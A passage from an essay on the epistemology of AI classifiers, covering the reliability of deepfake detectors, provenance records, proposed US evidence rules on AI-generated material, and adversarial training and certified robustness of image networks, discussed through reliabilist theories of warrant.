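Chandra and colleagues suggest that some of the detectors failed partly because they relied on correlations in academic collections that no longer hold, as the X-ray model relied on the space above patients' shoulders. Two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from newer "diffusion" generators, and further training reduced the gap to 5%. Even after that training, accuracy was 35% lower on videos with alterations to something other than a face, such as an object or the location. A network trained mainly on false faces may have a "fake" state that is only about false faces. If so, the network itself makes no mistake when it does not flag a genuine face in front of a false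 building, but a user who reads "genuine" is still misled.

A detector can also deserve trust for one of its labels and not the other. The best commercial image detector was right 99% of the time when it labelled an image "fake", but it missed 29% of the fakes. Another detector labelled nearly every image fake and was right about 63% of the time, so roughly 63% of the images were fakes. That means only about two-thirds of the images the commercial detector labelled "genuine" were genuine.

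Where fakes are rare, the detector's "fake" labels become less reliable than its "genuine" labels. From these figures, the detector appears to label about 1% of genuine pictures fake. If only one picture in 100 is a fake, just 42% of its "fake" labels will be correct, compared with more than 99% of its "genuine" labels. An editor who has read that the detector's "fake" labels are correct 99% of the time would be wrong about most of the pictures it flags.

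### Small changes to a fake

Deepfake detectors are classifiers, so attackers can perturb their inputs too. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Carlini and Farid attacked a detector with an AUC of 0.95. With full access to the detector, they lowered its AUC to 0.0005 by altering only the last binary digit of pixel values, a change of 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. At that AUC, the detector rated nearly every altered fake as more genuine than nearly every genuine picture. Without access to the detector, they still lowered its AUC to 0.22.

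Many fakes can evade detection without such a calculation. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a test in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most openly available detectors. In Chandra and colleagues' collection, background music lowered the accuracy of audio detectors by 18%, even after further training, and forgers often add music anyway. These are failures of constancy, because the detector's output changes even though the recording is just as fake with the music as without it.

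In the case of the dog on the steps, the user could look at the photograph and see that "cat" was wrong. Looking helps much less when a detector labels a deepfake "genuine", because a good deepfake looks genuine to people too. The user therefore has no easy defeater for the detector's report.

Any detector that has only the file is also limited, because whether a picture is fake depends on how it was made, and two identical files could have different histories. Detectors work because generators leave traces. Early generators, for example, left a faint checkerboard pattern, which engineers learned to reduce once they understood its cause. Such a trace is an artefact in Buckner's sense, and it can support a warranted belief as long as generators leave it. If generated pictures ever became statistically indistinguishable from recordings, a detector that had only the picture could do no better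 than guess.

### How much a photograph tells

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that a video carries information about an event if it changes the probability that the event happened. The amount of information depends on how much more likely such a video is if the event happened than if it did not. Deepfakes increase the number of convincing videos of events that never happened, so convincing videos carry less information, even when they are genuine.

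Bayes' theorem shows how large the loss can be:

$$\frac{P(\text{event} \mid \text{photo})}{P(\text{no event} \mid \text{photo})} = \frac{P(\text{photo} \mid \text{event})}{P(\text{photo} \mid \text{no event})} \times \frac{P(\text{event})}{P(\text{no event})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. For example, a photograph might show a mayor taking an envelope of cash from a builder. Before seeing it, a resident thinks the probability that this happened is 0.1. If it happened, the chance that such a photograph would turn up is 0.5. If it didn't, the chance is 0.001 when fakes are difficult to make. The likelihood ratio is then 500, and the resident should be 98% confident that the mayor took the money. If fakes become easy to make and the chance of seeing such a photograph when nothing happened rises to 0.1, the ratio falls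 to 5, and the resident should be 36% confident.

Suppose the photograph is genuine and the resident, who has never heard of deepfakes, is still 98% confident. An internalist would call the belief warranted, because nothing in the resident's evidence counts against it. A reliabilist who considers all photographs of this kind would not, since most of them are now misleading. On Burge's and Graham's theories, much depends on when the resident's habit of trusting photographs formed. If it formed when fakes were rare, the habit could still be working normally in surroundings that are no longer normal, and the belief would keep the first grade of warrant. The belief would not be safe, because it could easily have been false, as with the barn façades.

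An attacker can also fabricate a picture of something that really happened. If the mayor did take the money but nobody photographed it, a resident who believes a forged picture has a true belief for the wrong reason, as in the hidden barn case.

### A check on what people say

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini describes two ways recordings support testimony. A recording can correct a particular account, as when a tape contradicts a politician's denial. The possibility of being recorded also makes people more careful about what they say, even if nobody ever plays the recording. Rini worries that deepfakes could weaken both effects. If everyone expects fakes, the politician can dismiss the tape, and people who lie have less to fear from being recorded.

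Other philosophers think such fears are exaggerated. Joshua Habgood-Coote, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), points out that people have manipulated photographs for most of photography's history. He argues that recordings were trustworthy largely because of social norms about making and sharing them, and that proposed remedies for deepfakes focus too much on technology. Keith Raymond Harris, in *Video on Demand* (2021), argues that a video's power as evidence comes from its source as well as its content. A poor video from a trusted source may therefore be more convincing than a realistic one from a dubious source.

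The example of the mayor partly supports Harris. The figure of 0.1 was for a photograph that might have come from anywhere. If a newspaper's checks reduce that figure to 0.002 for the photographs it publishes, the ratio is 250, and a reader should be about 97% confident. In that case, deepfakes have mostly reduced the value of photographs without a known source as evidence.

But this reply gives up much of the independent check that Rini wanted to keep, because a recording that is only as reliable as the person who supplies it can't do much to check that person's claims. When convincing fakes were hard to make, even a tape from the mayor's worst enemy was some evidence, since few enemies could have forged it. Habgood-Coote is right that some could, and a picture editor in 1930 had good reason to ask where a photograph came from. How much has been lost therefore depends on how often people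 used to rely on recordings from sources they didn't trust, and neither the history of forgery nor the technology of deepfakes settles that.

### Records of origin

A separate record might show a picture's history when the picture alone cannot. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes a standard for such records. A camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed statement of how the file was made. Anyone can then check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since.

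Suppose that a tenth of genuine photographs like the one of the mayor come with a valid record, and one in 1,000 of the fakes does. The likelihood ratio for a photograph with a record is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.001} = 500$$

which is as strong as the photograph was before fakes became easy. A photograph without a record loses almost nothing, because most genuine ones lack it too. Its ratio falls only from 5 to 4.5.

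This changes as more cameras sign their pictures. If nine in ten genuine photographs had a record, a photograph without one would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.5, so it should lower the resident's confidence from 10% to about 5%. A genuine photograph from a witness's old phone would then count against the witness. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, similarly worries that when a file can't be verified on its own, "whoever holds its history wins".

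A signature can show that a certain camera took a picture, but the camera may have been pointing at a screen, which amounts to a presentation attack on the viewer. And if attackers could get fakes signed as though they came from a camera, the figure of one in 1,000 would rise. If it rose to one in 20, the ratio for a photograph with a record would be 10, barely better than without the system.

So records can restore much of the warrant, but it is a different kind of warrant. A person who simply believes a photograph relies on how it looks, while someone who checks the record can give a reason for believing it, which is that a trustworthy signer vouches for the file. Burge would call this justification rather than entitlement, and it is only as good as the person's grounds for trusting the signer.

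Watermarks do the opposite and label what generators produce. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* mentions new laws in California and the European Union that require them. A watermark is good evidence that a picture is artificial, but its absence is weak evidence that a picture is genuine as long as forgers can use a generator that doesn't add one.

### Fabricated evidence in court

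American federal courts have a low standard for admitting a recording. The party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the courts' rules, has drafted an additional rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). It has two steps:

1. A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item must present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication.
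2. If they do, the party offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic.

This is close to how philosophers treat defeaters. The mere possibility of a deepfake does not remove the warrant for believing a recording, but specific evidence of fabrication does, and the recording then needs further support. Requiring specific evidence makes sense because anyone can easily claim that a recording is fake. If guilty and innocent people are both nearly certain to call an incriminating video fake, the court learns almost nothing about the video from the accusation.

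The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also discusses the "liar's dividend", the advantage that a guilty person gains when people stop trusting recordings in general. In its note, the committee says that judges can already exclude evidence offered only to show that fakes are easy to make. In the example of the mayor's photograph, such evidence encourages the jury to use 0.1 as the rate of fakes when the rate for this kind of photograph may still be 0.001. It would be a misleading defeater, because it lowers the jury's confidence in a photograph that is as reliable as before.

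At the second step, a witness may help less than expected. According to the committee's note, someone with knowledge of an item may honestly believe a deepfake is genuine. A witness who says "that is the mayor" has only matched a face, as a face matcher does, but one who saw the envelope change hands offers independent evidence. If that testimony is 20 times as likely when the event happened as when it did not, it raises the probability of the event from 36% to 92%.

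Nobody knows how common fabricated evidence is. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of 931 had dealt with a challenge to evidence as a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But this count leaves out any fakes that nobody challenged.

The known cases suggest that courts catch clumsy deepfakes. In September 2025, Judge Victoria Kolakowski dismissed a California housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, over a video of a supposed witness. She noticed a monotone voice, a blurred face and repeated expressions, according to Jeffrey's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. EIN Presswire's *National Center for State Courts raises alarm over AI-generated evidence* describes the video as crude and the case as probably the first in which a court detected a deepfake submitted as authentic.

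Brinsa describes a more worrying case, in which prosecutors obtained an indictment in a Texas federal court based on an informant's fabricated recordings. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication, and nobody has established that AI produced the recordings.

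A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns output that everyone agrees came from AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who "pressed the button" but doesn't know how the system works. The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. Under the committee's note, if nobody can explain the process, an expert could describe the system's training and cite validation studies that found a low error rate in circumstances similar enough to the case.

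That is a reliabilist standard, and its requirement of similar circumstances is a practical answer to the generality problem. A deepfake detector's verdict would presumably need to meet the same standard. A lawyer who cited an AUC of 1.00 on an academic test set would have a weak case, because the same detectors have done much worse on material from social media.

Neither rule is in force. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance Rule 707 and to hold the deepfake rule in reserve. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. In October, the committee heard from technology companies. N+ reports that Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, told the committee she did not expect a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in the future. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes the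 committee as apparently split after that meeting.

Some lawyers think the existing rules are enough if judges understand the technology. National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* gives the example of a woman who brings the police recordings of threatening voicemails from a former partner. The calls came from a blocked number, she no longer has the phone, and he says the voice is a deepfake. Under the draft rule, his denial alone would not start an inquiry. If he also had evidence that somebody had cloned his voice, she would need more than the sound of the recordings, such as call logs that match his movements or something the caller mentioned that only he would have known.

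## Classifiers with a mathematical guarantee

Test results show only how a system performed against the attacks tried. For some classifiers, engineers can prove that no change below a stated size will alter the answer, a property called certified robustness. More often, they train a network to resist attacks and measure how well it does, without a proof.

### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training, the engineers attack their own network while they train it, and adjust its weights so that it gives the right label anyway. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the right label, they look for

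$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

In the inner part, the attacker picks the permitted change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss on the right label. In the outer part, the engineer picks the weights that keep this worst loss small on average.

The most an attacker can lower a linear classifier's score is exactly $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. In the earlier example, 10,000 weights of 0.01 add up to 100, so an attacker with an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 could lower the score by 2. If training made the classifier rely on only 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1, the sum would be 10 and the attacker could lower the score by only 0.2. A stop sign that scored 1 would still score at least 0.8 after an attack. But the classifier would ignore the other 9,900 pixels, some of which may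 have helped it classify ordinary pictures.

Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with a few steps along the gradient. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four ImageNet networks that were trained on three-step attacks and whose tests included 100-step attacks.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary models. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model in each category. All four models date from 2024, and Bunzel found no newer model on the leaderboard.

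| Pictures | Limit on the attack | Robust model, no attack | Robust model, attacked | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 units out of 255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total length | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 units per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 units per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The accuracy gap in the last column is larger than the loss caused by robustness, because the best ordinary models often have better designs or more training data. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. An insurer that nobody attacks would therefore get more false reports from a robust network than from an ordinary one, and on simple reliabilism its clerk's beliefs would have slightly less warrant.

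Measured accuracy under attack also depends on which attack is used. A score of 62.1% means that AutoAttack failed to make the network misclassify 62.1% of the pictures, but a better attack might succeed on some of them. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that many such tests use mismatched models or unverified code and can give a false sense of security. A proof would remove this doubt because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

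### Proof by adding noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the best-known method of proof for large networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the classifier on each copy, and give the most common answer as the answer for the picture.
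3. From the counts, estimate a lower limit $p_A$ on the probability of that answer under noise, and an upper limit $p_B$ on the probability of the runner-up.
4. Calculate the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. A change to the picture cannot alter the most common answer if its total length, the measure Gaziv and colleagues used for their attacks on people, is below $R$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the two points are 2.33 and −2.33, so $R$ is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

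The proof works because noisy copies of a picture largely overlap with noisy copies of a slightly altered one. A change of length 1 shifts the copies by two standard deviations of the noise. Even if the boundary between the two answers lies in the worst possible place, this shift lowers the top answer's share only from 99% to 63% and raises the runner-up's from 1% to 37%. A change of length 1.16 could make the two shares equal.

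The formula is exact, but its probabilities are estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certificate was wrong. With that procedure and the same noise, the certified radius is only about 1.9 even when the classifier gives every copy the same label. A user's warrant for believing a particular certificate is therefore partly statistical.

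Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by having a second network remove the noise before classification. These radii are small. In a picture with 150,528 values, a change of length 1.16 spread evenly moves each value by less than 1 unit out of 255. If the picture of the dog on the steps were that size, changing every value by 4 units would produce a change of length about 6, far outside the guarantee.

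Patches need a different proof because a patch can change a few pixels by any amount. In *PatchCleanser* (2022), Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal cover the picture with one mask at a time, using enough masks that at least one hides the patch wherever it is. If the classifier's answers differ, the program tries every second mask on each picture that gave a minority answer, and accepts that answer only if it stays the same each time. If the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, a false answer can't pass this test, because one of the second masks hides the patch. On ImageNet, this method certified 62.1% of test pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, or about a seventh of its width, and accuracy without an attack was 83.9%. The certified figure is for a single patch, so it doesn't cover a stop sign with several stickers.

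### Why the radius must vary

Each of these certificates covers one picture. Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call this local robustness and contrast it with global robustness. A buyer might reasonably want a global guarantee, which would hold with the same radius around every picture the network will ever see.

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that no useful classifier can guarantee the same answer for all changes to a realistic picture within a fixed radius if the realistic pictures are connected, meaning that gradual changes can turn any of them into any other without leaving the set. If one gradually changes a photograph of a barn into one of an empty field, in steps smaller than the radius, the guarantee requires the same answer at every step, so the network has to classify the empty field as a barn. Only a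 network that gives the same answer for every picture could meet the guarantee. Hornischer compares this with Timothy Williamson's argument about someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up imperceptibly until noon. If the person could always know that they felt cold, a similar chain of small steps would imply that they feel cold at noon.

Someone could deny that realistic pictures are connected, and for some tasks the classes may lie far enough apart. Someone else could require only that each picture have *some* radius, however small. Hornischer thinks this condition is too weak, because a typical network that outputs "yes" above a fixed score meets it automatically, whatever its training. He finds a probabilistic version more promising, in which most random variations of a picture must get the same answer. Smoothing measures something very similar, and it avoids the impossibility result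 because the radius can shrink to zero near the boundary between two answers. A clerk could use a small radius as a sign that a photograph is a borderline case for the network.

### Pixels and possible worlds

A certificate guarantees that a network's answer would stay the same if the pixels changed slightly. This resembles safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false, but safety requires the belief to stay true under small changes to the world. A network that always answers "no barn" never detects a barn, but it has an unlimited certified radius around every picture.

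Vandenburgh gives two examples in which the distance between images does not match the distance between possible worlds. In one, a patient stands a few centimetres to the side during a chest X-ray. That could easily have happened, but nearly every edge in the image falls on different pixels. If the move changes just 1% of the image's 150,528 values by half their range, the two images are about 19 apart, nearly 17 times the radius of 1.16. The certificate therefore does not guarantee that the diagnosis would have been the same.

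In the other example, a hospital has an X-ray of a patient with Covid. In another possible world, the patient is healthy, but somebody has hacked the records and replaced the X-ray with an image identical to the one in the first world. The distance between the two images is zero, so any certificate for one is a certificate for the other, though the diagnosis is true in the first world and false in the second. Vandenburgh considers these worlds far apart because so much would have to change to get from one to the other. That seems right for a secure hospital. In a hospital where hackers regularly replace images, the second world would be close, but the certificate would be the same.

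A certificate can still help the clerk. Suppose a photograph gets the answer "barn" with a radius of 1.16. If an attacker altered it by less than that, the network would also have answered "barn" to the original. The certificate thus removes one possible defeater, the suspicion that a tiny edit is responsible for the answer. But a larger change can move a photograph of a farmhouse well into the region where the network answers "barn". The altered photograph may then get a large radius too, so the clerk cannot tell from the radius whether an attacker has made such a change.

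### Ignoring changes that matter

Some small changes to a picture should alter the answer. Suppose a hazy barn on the horizon covers 6 by 8 pixels, or 144 values, and differs from the field around it by 0.09 in each. Painting over the barn to match the field changes the picture by a length of 12 × 0.09 = 1.08. If the answer "barn" was certified with a radius of 1.16, the network's answer must stay the same even though the barn is gone. This radius allows the removal of a whole object, although it amounts to less than one unit per value when the change is spread out.

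Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They made limited changes to images so that people saw a different digit, but robust networks, including one with a proof of robustness, often kept the old answer. The proof correctly guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same, even though that answer was now wrong. These images are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. They also differ from the pictures that people and a robust network both relabelled, because here the network keeps its old answer.

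The problem is how distance is measured. No single limit on total pixel change can include every harmless change and exclude every important one, as the examples of the sideways patient and the vanished barn show. Hornischer suggests that human judgements of similarity may follow a different geometry. Until someone can specify that geometry mathematically, a larger certified radius will not always make a network better at tracking whether a barn is present.

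### Reasons to trust the system

Since a certificate does not establish that an answer is true, a user's trust needs other support. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed an account of that support in 2018, which they call computational reliabilism. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, an article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, quote its central claim: a person's belief about a result is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process. Durán and Formanek also ask for reasons to think the process reliable, which ordinary reliabilism does not. They list four sources:

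- verification and validation, which check the program and compare its results with data
- robustness analysis
- a history of successful or unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge

None of these requires an explanation of how the network reached a particular answer. They are mostly external to its workings, which makes the account attractive for networks that nobody can follow step by step. On this account, a certificate is a form of robustness analysis and so one reason for trust among several.

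Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, now sorts the indicators into technical performance, scientific practice, and acceptance by scientific and other communities after debate and testing. His favourite cautionary example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. They reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to about 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not merely memorised the photographs. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán denies that these results justify any belief about who is a criminal, because the network was not connected to any existing knowledge about crime.

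It is less clear that a reliabilist can say this. If the network were right 95% of the time about new people, a belief based on it would come from a reliable process, however little criminology went into it. The better objection is that success on one collection of pictures is poor evidence of success elsewhere, as with the X-ray model. On that reading, scientific knowledge matters because it helps people judge where a network will keep working. A certificate would not help, since one can certify the criminality network as easily as any other, by adding noise to its pictures.

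Durán also answers Humphreys's argument about strange errors, such as labelling a cube a hippopotamus. He distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error that recurs when the program is rerun under similar conditions is probably systematic. An adversarial error will nearly always recur, because a network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same pixels. For systematic errors, Durán proposes limiting the claim of reliability to specified conditions. A face recogniser may be reliable for bare faces but not for masked ones, and the barn network may be reliable for pictures that no customer could have edited.

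Schmidt and Blatt want three changes to the theory. First, they include the user in the process that has to be reliable. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take it as beyond doubt while an experienced operator treats it with caution, so the same output can be part of an unreliable process for the novice and a reliable one for the operator. A clerk could make the novice's mistake by reading "certified" on the screen as "certainly a barn", and might then form less reliable beliefs than a clerk who never saw the word.

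Second, they argue that the required rate of true beliefs rises with the moral stakes. A police officer who uses a robot's radiation map to search a suspected bomb laboratory needs a much more reliable process than somebody sorting holiday photographs. This is plausible as a rule for when to act, but whether it also applies to warrant is disputed, as Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge. One can hold instead that the officer and the person sorting photographs have equally good grounds for their beliefs, but that the officer should not act on them yet.

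Third, most users cannot assess any of the four sources themselves, so they need institutions that test systems and publish the results. The testers would need developers to describe their main design choices and the failures they expect. Schmidt and Blatt add that attacks make Durán and Formanek's list problematic as it stands, and that robustness analysis may have to continue as long as a system is in use. A mathematical certificate can be part of that work, but an inspector would also ask who can edit the pictures and how the clerk reads the screen.

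### When being right is not enough

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* accepts that a reliable network can justify belief even if nobody can explain its answers, but argues that some decisions need moral as well as epistemic justification. When a court uses a risk score to help set someone's prison term, that person should be able to contest the score, and somebody should be answerable for it. The prisoner cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances. The paper therefore recommends human procedures around such a model, which it calls a moral "wrapper".

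The insurer might owe its customers something similar. If the network reports "no barn" and the insurer refuses a claim, a certificate shows only that slightly different pixels would have led to the same refusal. The customer needs to be able to send a second photograph and have a person look at it. This objection concerns how the insurer acts on the report and leaves open whether the clerk's belief was warranted. But a right to contest the result would also give the insurer new evidence, making its later beliefs more reliable.

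Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article does not require a certified radius or a minimum accuracy under attack, so a provider may be able to comply by controlling who can submit pictures, as Vandenburgh would allow.

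As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to those in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The duty would probably apply to the X-ray model, as a medical device, but probably not to the barn network, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes life and health insurance but not buildings insurance. The list also leaves out software that only confirms that people are who they say they are, such as the bank's face matcher.
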